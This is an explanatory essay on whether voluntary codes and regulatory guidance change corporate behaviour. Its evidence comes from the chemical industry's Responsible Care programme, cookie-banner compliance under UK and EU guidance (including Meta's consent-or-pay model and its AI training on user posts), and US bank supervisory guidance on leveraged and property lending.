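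The harm can also move through leakage, which occurs when an activity shifts to actors that the rule or guidance does not cover. For instance, when US bank regulators discouraged risky leveraged lending, lenders outside the guidance could take over some of the business. A study of only the covered companies will miss this shift.

Declared compliance is by far the easiest kind to measure, so most of the evidence is about it. For example, published scores of how well AI companies keep their voluntary commitments rely heavily on what the companies disclose. These scores are useful, particularly where disclosure is itself one of the commitments, but they are weak evidence about anything that happens out of public view.

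### What would show that soft law caused a change?

A study needs a baseline, a comparison group and a measurement that does not rely on what companies report about themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of the companies that signed a code already met its terms before signing, and 60% meet them two years later. The improvement is only 20 percentage points, which the 60% figure alone would not show.

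Some of that improvement might have happened anyway. If compliance among companies that did not sign rose from 30% to 45% over the same period, perhaps because of a court case or a cheaper technology, the best estimate of the code's effect is

(60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the code, and that the code did not affect the companies that stayed out.

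Companies choose whether to sign a voluntary code, so those that sign often already differ from those that don't, which creates a selection effect. If careful companies sign and careless ones don't, signatories will behave better even if the code does nothing. A regulator testing warning letters could avoid this problem by choosing at random which companies receive one first. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to a voluntary code, so they have to correct for the difference statistically.

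Independent measurement matters because signing a voluntary commitment can change what companies report. A company that has promised to improve has a reason to present its figures favourably. It may also start to measure more carefully, and so look worse than a rival that did not check.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme is unusually easy to study because the US government was already collecting the data. Since 1987, larger plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA, whether or not their owners belong to any programme. Researchers therefore have a baseline from before 1989 and can compare members with non-members. Companies report the figures themselves, but they are legally required to do so.

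King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned roughly a third of the plants. To see which plants were dirtier than others of their kind, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry.

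Members polluted more than non-members from the start. They tended to work in more polluting branches, and their plants also polluted more than similar plants in the same branch. This contradicts the usual assumption that the best companies volunteer. A firm with a bad record has more to gain from the protection membership provides.

King and Lenox compared how fast members and non-members of Responsible Care were reducing their emissions before and after the programme began. Looking only at the industry's emissions before and after would have made the programme seem very successful, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. Allowing for firm size and other differences, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points.

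King and Lenox offer a more favourable interpretation, that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies outside the programme and so pushed them to clean up. If so, the comparison understates the public benefit, because the programme also affected the comparison group.

King and Lenox also looked at the years from 1990 alone and found that members again improved more slowly than similar firms. But when they compared each firm only with its own record in other years, which removes any permanent difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies entirely on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

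In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that the selection effect could distort such results in either direction. A plain comparison makes the programme look worse than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, and better than it was if they were going to clean up regardless.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. If local regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow has more reason to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing else has changed there. Such differences let researchers estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining. This method, known as instrumental variables,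 does not work if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used statistical tests to check for this.

The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average, and several versions of its analysis showed a 7–9% rise in air pollution per employee. Because the estimate changed this much between drafts, the 15.9% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, which agrees with King and Lenox.

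For accidents, the same two economists found a large benefit. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter as many. Even the lower figure would save about $180 million a year. (In slides on the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's total losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.)

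One plausible reason Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion injures the company's own workers, destroys its equipment and gets into the news. Preventing one brings a large private benefit, so a company has reason to use what it learns from other members. Routine emissions are less visible and mostly harm other people. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care worked best where B and R were already high.

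Critics of the original Responsible Care programme focused on its lack of outside checks. The association behind it had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes and notes that the more successful ones often use third parties. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to be certified by outside auditors.

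Adding third-party certification made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding on accidents because they tested what certification added to an existing programme. Serious accidents are also rare, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

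Responsible Care's auditors may have been checking the wrong thing, because its codes specified management practices and left each company to choose its own targets. A company could therefore pass an audit without reducing its emissions. King and Lenox had suggested that a programme needs informed outsiders who can also impose sanctions. Their example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them, so the regulator's power may only partly explain that programme's better reputation.

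## Did companies follow guidance on the GDPR?

The best evidence is on cookie consent, where most large websites fell short of the guidance until a regulator contacted them. Of the UK's 1,000 most used websites, 41.5% passed the regulator's checks without any contact, and 97.9% passed after it had contacted the rest. Cookies are easy to check because anyone can load a page and record which ones it sets, so researchers don't have to rely on companies' own reports.

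### What the guidance interprets

The European Data Protection Board issues guidelines and opinions for the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and national authorities such as France's CNIL add their own. The UK left this system when it left the EU but kept a near-identical version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes guidance on that version.

The duty to ask for consent is hard law, which in the EU comes from the ePrivacy Directive. The UK has the same rule in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining ePrivacy Regulations (PECR)*. Guidance covers the details, especially the design of consent banners.

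Regulators don't always agree on how easy a cookie banner should make it to refuse. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) notes that France's CNIL and a task force of the European Data Protection Board want refusing to be as easy as accepting, while Italy's regulator says that a visitor's first action on a site must aim at giving consent and never at refusing it.

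Cookie studies usually count two kinds of failure together. Some websites set advertising cookies before the visitor has chosen, which breaks the law whatever any guidance document says. Others show a large "accept" button and hide "reject" behind a settings menu, which goes against most regulators' reading of the law. Studies that count both measure compliance with a binding rule as guidance interprets it, so they can't isolate the effect of the guidance.

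### The UK's top 1,000 websites

In late 2023 the ICO announced that it was checking the UK's 100 most popular websites, and it then wrote to 53 of them. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that 52 of the 53 changed how they used advertising cookies. The exception was the gossip forum Tattle Life. By January 2025 the ICO (2025) had assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them, and it announced that it would extend the review to the top 1,000.

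Each website had to pass three checks:

1. It stored no non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor could accept or reject them.
2. It made rejecting those cookies as easy as accepting them.
3. It placed none of them on the device of a visitor who had not consented.

When a site failed, the ICO wrote to its operator describing the shortcomings. If nothing changed, the ICO opened an investigation. In 17 cases it then issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns a company that the regulator intends to order changes. The ICO (2025) published the results that December.

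| Result at the most recent test | Websites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without any intervention | 415 | 41.5% |
| Passed after the ICO intervened | 564 | 56.4% |
| Still failing | 21 | 2.1% |

The share of the 1,000 sites that passed rose from 41.5% to 97.9%. Of the 585 that failed at first, 564 (96.4%) corrected the problem, at least 547 of them without a preliminary notice. By April 2026, 992 sites were passing, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

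The ICO had been publishing guidance on the cookie consent rule since 2011, but with guidance alone, most of the country's biggest websites still failed at least one check. The letters worked much better. The decision rule above would predict this, since the letters raised the probability of a sanction (p).

The technical changes needed to comply can also be quick. The ICO spent nearly two years investigating Sky Betting and Gaming, which had set advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived. The company changed its website the day after the ICO notified it of the infringement, and received a reprimand instead of a fine. It could presumably have made the change earlier. Websites that comply mainly lose advertising revenue, and few companies will give that up while their competitors keep it.

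### How far to trust the UK figures

The ICO designed the checks, ran the campaign and graded the result, and it has an interest in reporting success. The ICO (2026) refused a request for the list of 1,000 websites and the data on them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same sites.

Each result also describes a single moment. A website could restore its old banner the following week, and the ICO has said it will keep testing because it worries about this. The April figure is mildly reassuring, since it would probably have shown if many sites had gone back to their old banners, but the ICO doesn't say how many of the sites it had retested by then.

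A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The ICO set out to check every site on its list, so it did not deliberately leave a set of similar sites alone. During the campaign, in June 2025, the UK also passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which raises the maximum fine under PECR 35-fold (Rijo 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). Some operators may have fixed their banners because of the new fines and would have done so without a letter.

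There is also a bias in the other direction. The ICO had been publicising its campaign since 2023, so some of the 415 sites that passed "without any intervention" may have complied because they expected a letter. If so, 41.5% overstates the share of websites that would have complied without the campaign, and the campaign had a larger effect than it appears.

Two outside counts are far less flattering to UK websites. The trade publication Decision Marketing, in *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*, reports on a 2026 audit of 200 household-name sites by ALT Agency, a marketing firm in Birmingham. It found 120 of them (60%) setting tracking cookies before the visitor had agreed. But ALT Agency counted analytics cookies, which measure how people use a site, while the ICO checked only advertising cookies. Since February 2026 UK law has also allowed some analytics cookies without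 consent if visitors can opt out. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the ICO's figures are wrong, though it does suggest that they cover only part of what happens on these sites. (ALT Agency may also hope to be hired to fix the problem.)

The other count covers all 624 gambling websites licensed in Britain. Tupikova (2026), in *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies*, reports that researchers found manipulative design on 86% of the consent banners and no option to reject on 24%. The 86% figure depends on a stricter standard than the ICO's. The 24% figure is closer to what the ICO checked, and it is many times the failure rate that the ICO reports for the top 1,000 websites. The ICO had already publicly reprimanded one gambling company, Sky Betting, in 2024. Most of the 624 sites are probably too small to be on the ICO's list, so the most likely explanation is that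 its campaign had much less effect on websites it didn't check.

### What independent crawls found in Europe

The best evidence for the EU comes from Dimova and colleagues, who reconstructed old cookie banners from web archives. They took 11,364 websites with national domain names from 30 countries (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and loaded archived copies of each site from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Software then found the banners and classified their buttons.

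The main result comes from 2,479 websites that had a banner throughout. The number offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) in 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in 2024. The test was lenient, because it counted reject options that visitors had to open a second screen to find, but more than two-thirds of the websites still failed it after six years of the GDPR.

The trend is more reliable than the exact levels. In a manual check of 500 sites, the software had detected only about half the banners that people found, and it missed about a third of the banners without a reject button. The archives also recorded the sites from American internet addresses, although results from European addresses differed only modestly. Other researchers have found similarly low compliance using other methods. Dimova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, which found that 15% of consent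 banners met minimal GDPR requirements.

These results make the ICO's low starting figure believable. They also provide a rough substitute for the missing control group. Reject options became about 28 percentage points more common in the 30 countries over six years, while the ICO's pass rate rose by 56 points in about two. The two studies measured different things on different websites, but the general trend in Europe looks much too slow to explain the UK's improvement.

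Countries that publish guidance have more compliant cookie banners. Dimova and colleagues found that a country's compliance rate correlated more strongly with whether its regulator had published guidance on cookies (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases it had brought (0.42). In their country figures for September 2024, a reject option appeared on an average of 38% of banners in the twelve countries with national guidance and 24% in the ten without.

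This isn't enough to show that guidance works better than enforcement. Five of the twelve regulators published their guidance in 2022 or later, after most of the study period had passed. Austria had the third-highest average for the whole period, but its regulator published only in 2023, so its guidance can't have contributed much to that average. A regulator that takes privacy seriously will probably both publish guidance and bring cases, and companies in its country will probably already expect scrutiny. Slovakia reached 43% with no national guidance and no recorded cases, perhaps because companies there copied banners from elsewhere.

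### The suppliers of consent banners

Many websites buy their cookie banner from a specialist supplier, known as a consent management platform. In the European sample, the share of websites using one rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. By 2024, three suppliers (OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google) held over 60% of that market. This seems to make regulators' work easier, since changing one supplier's default banner could fix thousands of websites.

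The ICO approached the suppliers that provide cookie banners to nearly 80% of the UK's top 500 websites, and it says they changed their products so that the banners comply by default. OneTrust and Usercentrics (which merged with Cookiebot) wrote templates for the UK that follow the ICO's guidance. Some of the 564 corrected websites may therefore have improved because a supplier changed its product.

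Dimova and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that suppliers had little influence on compliance and barely reacted to regulators. In 2024, 55% of websites using Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% of those that had built their own banner. If suppliers were driving the improvement, most customers of a given supplier should have added the option at about the same time, but this never happened. Websites with and without a supplier improved together, which suggests that the owners made the decision.

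In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, sent complaints to about 500 websites that used the supplier OneTrust. By August, 42% of them had fixed the problems. The supplier had not changed, so pressure on the website owners is the better explanation for the fixes.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The European data end in September 2024, before most of the ICO's work with suppliers, and they don't cover the UK. During those years regulators mostly targeted website owners. Suppliers had little reason to act, because their customers want visitors to click "accept", and some suppliers sell tools for raising the acceptance rate. The ICO, by contrast, asked suppliers directly to act. Suppliers can probably spread compliance quickly when a regulator presses them, but there is little evidence that they do so unprompted.

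### France: guidance in 2020, fines in 2021

In France, the best-known fines came more than a year after the guidance, which makes it easier to tell their effects apart. The CNIL adopted its recommendation on cookies on 17 September 2020 and gave companies until the end of March 2021 to adapt. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

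Dimova and colleagues found no increase in reject buttons on French websites after the recommendation or the deadline comparable to the one after the fines. They counted 16% more compliant websites in March 2022 and a further 22% by September. Google announced in April 2022 that it would redesign its banner, and it did so across the EU. Most of the websites that changed had not been fined, so the French fines influenced many companies beyond the two that paid them.

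The fines may explain less of the French increase than this timing suggests. Reject buttons also spread in the rest of Europe during 2022, and noyb was filing waves of complaints in the same period. France followed the general European pattern quite closely, so some of its increase would probably have happened without the fines. A CNIL employee co-wrote the study, although its finding that the CNIL's recommendation had no visible effect does not favor the agency.

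When the fines came, companies could still learn from the recommendation what the CNIL wanted, and Google redesigned its banner along those lines. Without published guidance, other websites would have learned from a fine that something was wrong with Google's banner, but much less about how to fix their own.

### Consent or pay

Some of the UK websites that the ICO contacted responded by letting visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying a fee. Meta had introduced the same model for Facebook and Instagram in November 2023, and the Board's Opinion 08/2024 was largely a response to it.

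The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) objected to offering only those two choices because a user who refuses both loses access to the service, which may be important to their social or professional life. Seven months later, Meta introduced something close to the Board's suggestion of a free version with less intrusive advertising. However, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a binding EU law for the largest technology companies, required much the same thing, so Meta may not have been responding to the opinion.

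| Date | Regulators | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | Users must accept tracking or pay €9.99 a month on the web |
| April 2024 | The Board publishes its opinion | |
| July 2024 | The European Commission finds provisionally that Meta is in breach of the DMA | |
| November 2024 | | Cuts the fee to €5.99 and adds a free version with less personalised ads |
| April 2025 | The Commission finds that the 2023 model breached the DMA and fines Meta €200 million | |
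| June 2025 | The Commission warns of daily fines | Makes minor changes |
| January 2026 | | Redesigns the choice again |

Meta's own explanation doesn't make clear which text mattered. *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023), a Meta post that the company later updated, attributes the original subscription to both the GDPR and the DMA. It attributes the November 2024 change to demands from EU regulators, without saying which ones. IAPP's *Meta reshapes EU personalized advertising offerings again* traces the subscription partly to a binding GDPR decision in January 2023, in which the Irish regulator told Meta that it could no longer rely on its contract with users. *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?* (Chan, 2024) attributes the November 2024 change to pressure from Brussels over digital competition, which points to the DMA.

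The later changes are easier to attribute. *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) describes the April 2025 decision as concerning users' right to a service that uses less of their data. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the Commission threatened daily fines after Meta offered only limited changes. Meta then promised the January 2026 version, and the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) presents that promise as a step to comply with the DMA. By March 2026, almost two years after the opinion, data protection authorities had still not decided the GDPR complaints against Meta.

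The DMA therefore probably explains the timing of Meta's change. During part of this period, Meta was also asking a court to annul the Board's opinion, a sign that it had not accepted the guidance. The opinion could still have influenced the content of the change, because the DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent and the Board is the main interpreter of that definition.

In September 2025 Meta launched a subscription in the UK with only the two original choices. The UK has no DMA, and the ICO's guidance on consent or pay is more permissive than the Board's opinion. The ICO's guidance lists four factors for judging each model individually, and the ICO says it wants such models to be economically viable. Comparing the UK with the EU therefore can't show whether the EU's binding law or its stricter guidance made the difference.

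Whether Meta now complies is also disputed. The Commission said that the January 2026 version would give users an effective choice. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by the European federation of consumer groups, accepts that Meta made improvements, such as removing a screen that told users they were "all set" before they had reached the option for less personalised ads. But that option still appears only after a first screen about whether to pay, and users who choose it must sit through ad breaks. BEUC also expects the fully personalised version to be preselected for most people. BEUC campaigns for consumers and had filed complaints against earlier versions, so its legal conclusions are those of an opponent, but anyone with an account can check its description of the screens.

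### Training AI models on personal data

Opinion 28/2024 dealt with questions that companies badly wanted answered. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on its European users' public posts after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to wait. That September, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board when a model counts as anonymous and therefore falls outside the GDPR. It also asked how developers can justify training and using a model without people's consent, and what happens to a model if its developer used data unlawfully to train it.

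In its December 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Under the three-stage test described by Euronews (2024), the developer must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The Board left regulators to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024).

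Meta treated the opinion as permission. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead with the training and said the Board had confirmed that its original approach was lawful. This overstated the opinion, which had not approved any particular company's plans.

National authorities reacted more cautiously. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* reports that regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Czechia and Hamburg told users how to object to Meta training AI on their posts. The Dutch, French and Italian authorities added that they were still assessing with the Irish regulator whether the plan was legal. In May the Irish regulator said that Meta had responded to its recommendations with clearer notices, an easier objection form and more time for users to object. A few days later, a court in Cologne refused to stop the training, and Meta began on 27 May.

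The opinion seems to have given regulators a common list of questions and Meta enough confidence to proceed. It is much harder to tell whether Meta complied, because the opinion lists factors and leaves the result to a case-by-case assessment. Guidance like that rules out very little, so a company can nearly always claim to have followed it.

### Do the opinions stretch the law?

CADE Project's *EU Court dismisses Meta’s challenge to EDPB’s ‘consent or pay’ opinion* summarises Meta's complaint that the opinion created new obligations. The General Court never decided whether Meta was right. The GDPR indeed does not mention a free version with less personalised advertising. Meta also relies on a 2023 Court of Justice judgment, which said that users who refuse tracking must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta reads this as an endorsement of subscriptions.

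The Board replies that it is only interpreting the words "freely given" in the law. It reads the Court as allowing a fee only where one is necessary and appropriate, with every other condition for valid consent still applying. The Board also left room for exceptions. It wrote that a choice between tracking and payment will not produce valid consent "in most cases", and it asked platforms to consider a free alternative without saying that they must always provide one.

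The judgment can be read either way. The Court clearly accepted that a company can sometimes charge, so the Board's strong preference for a free alternative goes further than the Court did. But a legislature that writes "freely given" into a law leaves someone to decide how much pressure is too much, and a regulator has to take a view on that before it can enforce the rule. The complaint would be stronger if the Board had declared every such model unlawful.

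Critics of the AI opinion mostly object that it decided too little. Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, complains that the Board took months to produce a text that national authorities still had to interpret, while the UK quickly allowed Meta to train on its users' public data under nearly the same law. The digital rights network EDRi, in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), objects that the same fifteen-week process was too short.

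A regulator can seek a change in the law instead of interpreting it boldly. The ICO did this when it came to think that the UK's consent rule was too strict for some low-risk advertising. It decided to advise the government on where to relax the rule, and says it will enforce the rule as it stands until the law changes.

Companies may wait for guidance even when a change in the law relaxes the rules. The UK's new exceptions to the consent rule came into force in February 2026, but few websites seem to have used them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. One possible reason is that the ICO didn't finalise its guidance on the exceptions until the end of April.

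## Do banks follow supervisory guidance?

Large US banks have followed supervisory guidance once their examiners showed that they would act on it. In 2013, federal supervisors issued guidance on risky corporate loans, but banks kept increasing this lending. The supervisors clarified the guidance in November 2014, and the most closely supervised banks cut back. Lenders not covered by the guidance then took over the business and borrowed more from banks.

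### How examiners give guidance its force

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many of the other state-chartered banks. Their examiners can read a bank's loan files, so they see far more of its conduct than a privacy regulator can by loading a website.

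Most of the banking agencies' guidance is backed by binding law that lets them act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices. Departing from guidance is not necessarily unsafe, and an agency that wants to penalise a bank has to show that the bank did something unsafe. But examiners can put pressure on a bank long before the agency tries to penalise it.

An examiner who dislikes a loan can rate it below "pass", as "special mention", "substandard" or "doubtful". According to the law firm White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a bank that made such loans risked criticism from its examiners and possibly a lower rating for the whole bank. Examiners issue some of this criticism as "matters requiring attention", a warning to the bank's management. *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation* (Bassett and Marsh,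 2014) adds that supervisors may get involved in the bank's decisions. A poor rating can also raise the price of the bank's deposit insurance and delay a merger.

Almost all of this happens in private, because examination reports and ratings are confidential. This makes the pressure harder to contest and compliance harder to study. Outsiders can't count how often examiners criticised a bank over a guidance document, so researchers have had to infer compliance from what banks lent.

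### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

Leveraged lending means loans to companies that already have a lot of debt relative to their earnings, often to pay for a takeover. After the 2008 financial crisis it grew quickly, and lenders accepted weaker protections. In March 2013 the three agencies replaced their 2001 guidance with a more specific text.

The guidance contained two numerical markers. The first was total debt of more than six times a company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), which the agencies said "raises concerns for most industries". Under the second, examiners would generally expect a borrower to be able to repay all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years.

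A company that earns $100 million a year on this measure and owes $650 million has debt of 6.5 times its earnings, which is over the first marker. To repay half its debt in time, it would need between $46 million and $65 million a year, on top of interest and taxes. If it couldn't find that money and nobody else backed the debt, an examiner might rate the loan below "pass" on the day the bank made it. This applied even if the bank planned to sell the loan immediately, because the agencies were worried about risk to the whole financial system as well as to the bank.

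Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, carried out the best-known study of whether banks complied. They compared three groups of lenders:

- the banks that the Federal Reserve supervised most closely, through a committee for institutions that could threaten US financial stability
- other banks
- nonbanks, such as private equity firms

They followed these groups over three periods: before the guidance, between March 2013 and the clarification of November 2014, and after the clarification.

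The agencies let each bank write its own definition of a leveraged loan, so researchers needed one of their own. In Liberty Street Economics' earlier *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), the same three economists counted as leveraged those syndicated term loans (loans shared by several lenders) with an interest rate at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the usual benchmark. They called this cutoff conservative, since some people in the market used 1.5 points. They left out credit lines because leveraged loans tend to be term loans.

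Bank lending rose after the original guidance. After the clarification, only the most closely supervised banks cut back.

The 2016 analysis dated the decline earlier. In its charts, leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then fell, which would suggest that banks responded to the original guidance. The later date is more convincing because Calem, Correa and Lee (2017) also reached it, using different data. In *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, they used the supervisors' register of large syndicated loans, counted loans to companies with low credit ratings as leveraged, and found no effect until the clarification.

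In the clarification, a set of answers to frequently asked questions, the agencies stated, among other things, that the guidance covered loans a bank bought from others, loans it meant to sell, and loans by a banking group's nonbank subsidiaries. Banks could no longer argue that much of their business fell outside the text. They may also have concluded that their supervisors were serious. The studies can't separate the effects of these two changes, but under the decision rule above, either would raise p, the probability of a sanction, much as the ICO's letters about cookies did.

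### Which banks cut back?

Calem and his co-authors disagree with Kim's group about which banks responded. In the year after the clarification, leveraged loans made up a share of banks' syndicated lending that was about 27 percentage points below its average since the crisis. Calem and colleagues found a similar response at American and foreign banks, and at banks that took part in the Federal Reserve's 2015 stress tests and banks that didn't. (A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession.)

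Kim's comparison of closely supervised banks with other banks is useful because both groups faced the same competition from nonbanks. If nonbanks had simply been taking business from banks, both groups should have lost some.

The disagreement may come partly from how the economists grouped the banks. The most closely supervised group included foreign banks such as Barclays and Deutsche Bank, so a comparison of American with foreign banks would have had closely supervised banks on both sides. But that doesn't explain why banks outside the stress tests responded similarly.

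The Federal Reserve added losses on leveraged loans to its 2015 stress tests just after the clarification, so banks might have cut these loans to do better in the tests rather than to follow the guidance. Calem's group ruled this out because banks that didn't take the tests cut back too. That argument is weaker if Kim's group is right that only the most closely supervised banks responded, because the large American banks among them also took the tests. Either way, the pressure came from supervisors, but it is less certain how much of it came from the guidance.

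The evidence has one advantage over most studies of soft law because banks did not choose whether the guidance covered them. This avoids the kind of selection effect that complicates research on Responsible Care. Most of these economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies that wrote the guidance, though their findings were hardly favorable to it.

### Where the loans went

The guidance is one of the clearest cases of leakage. After the clarification, nonbanks took the business that the closely supervised banks gave up. Kim and colleagues also found that nonbanks increased their borrowing from banks, possibly to pay for the new loans. If so, some of the risk returned to the banks indirectly. They concluded that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending but that its effect on the safety of the financial system was less clear.

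Even the loans that stayed with banks changed in ways the agencies had not wanted. *Impact of Leveraged Lending Guidance* (Schenck and Shi, 2022) examines loans with nonbank participants that the largest American banks arranged between 2010 and 2015. After the guidance, leveraged lending became less common and less risky, and some of the risky lending moved to nonbanks. But covenants became weaker. These are promises in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below a certain level, that let a lender step in early when a borrower gets into trouble. The agencies had named missing covenants as one of their reasons for writing new guidance. Interest margins fell too, which may only reflect safer borrowers but could also mean that lenders were competing harder.

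Whether leakage does harm depends partly on how well the new lenders behave. Banks usually monitor their borrowers. *Non-bank lending and firm performance* (Biswas, Ozkan and Yin, 2025) compares companies that borrowed from nonbanks with similar companies that borrowed from banks, using American syndicated loans from 1997 to 2016. Over the three years after the loan, the nonbanks' borrowers earned 1.1% less a year. They also took more risk, bought more companies and expanded faster.

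Riskier companies may simply be more likely to borrow from nonbanks. To isolate the effect of nonbank lending, Biswas and his co-authors used the guidance and the fact that some states have stricter bank regulators than others. After the clarification, banks cut leveraged lending in the strict states, and borrowers there became more likely to use a nonbank. Those borrowers then became less profitable and took more risk.

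This is decent evidence that the guidance harmed borrowers, but it doesn't show that nonbanks caused all of the harm. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some companies in strict states may have found it harder to borrow from anyone. Kim's group found no sign that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. Biswas's group also cite an earlier study of medium-sized companies, which found that nonbanks' borrowers performed about as well as banks' borrowers after adjusting for differences between the companies.

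People who agree that leakage happened draw opposite lessons from it. Banking Dive reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has cited the rise of private credit, a market of more than a trillion dollars in which nonbanks lend directly to companies, as a sign that regulators have overburdened banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former chair of the FDIC, has stressed that these lenders are regulated much more lightly, that some have a lot of debt, and that they have deep connections to banks. Bessent's argument supports asking less of banks, while Gruenberg's supports asking more of nonbanks. The studies are consistent with both views because each compares banks under the guidance with lenders outside it, and none tests what happens when the same expectations apply to all lenders.

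### The 2006 guidance on property lending

Banks responded faster to an earlier guidance document that set clearer thresholds. By the mid-2000s, small and medium-sized banks were lending heavily on commercial property, such as offices, shops and housing developments. The Federal Register's *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices* (2006) reports that examiners had seen some of these banks relax lending standards under competitive pressure. The agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 and finalised it that December.

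Under the proposal, a bank would attract closer scrutiny if its commercial property loans exceeded 300% of its capital, or if its loans for construction and land development exceeded 100%. Capital is roughly the money that can absorb a bank's losses, so a bank with $50 million of capital would reach the first threshold at $150 million of property loans. Banks complained that the thresholds were too low. In the final version, the agencies applied the 300% threshold only to banks whose property lending had also grown by more than half in three years. This spared few banks, since 83% of those above the threshold had grown at least that fast. The agencies insisted that the thresholds were not limits, but bankers feared that examiners would treat them as limits.

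| Threshold | Banks above it at the end of 2005 | At the end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property loans above 300% of capital | 14% | 8% |
| Construction and land loans above 100% of capital | 23% | 7% |

These figures alone are weak evidence, because the property market collapsed in between. More than 35% of the banks that began above the 300% threshold had failed or merged by the end of the period. Bassett and Marsh, both at the Federal Reserve, therefore compared banks above and below the thresholds, adjusting for local economic conditions, the quality of each bank's loans and its earlier growth. Property lending still grew substantially more slowly at the banks above the thresholds.

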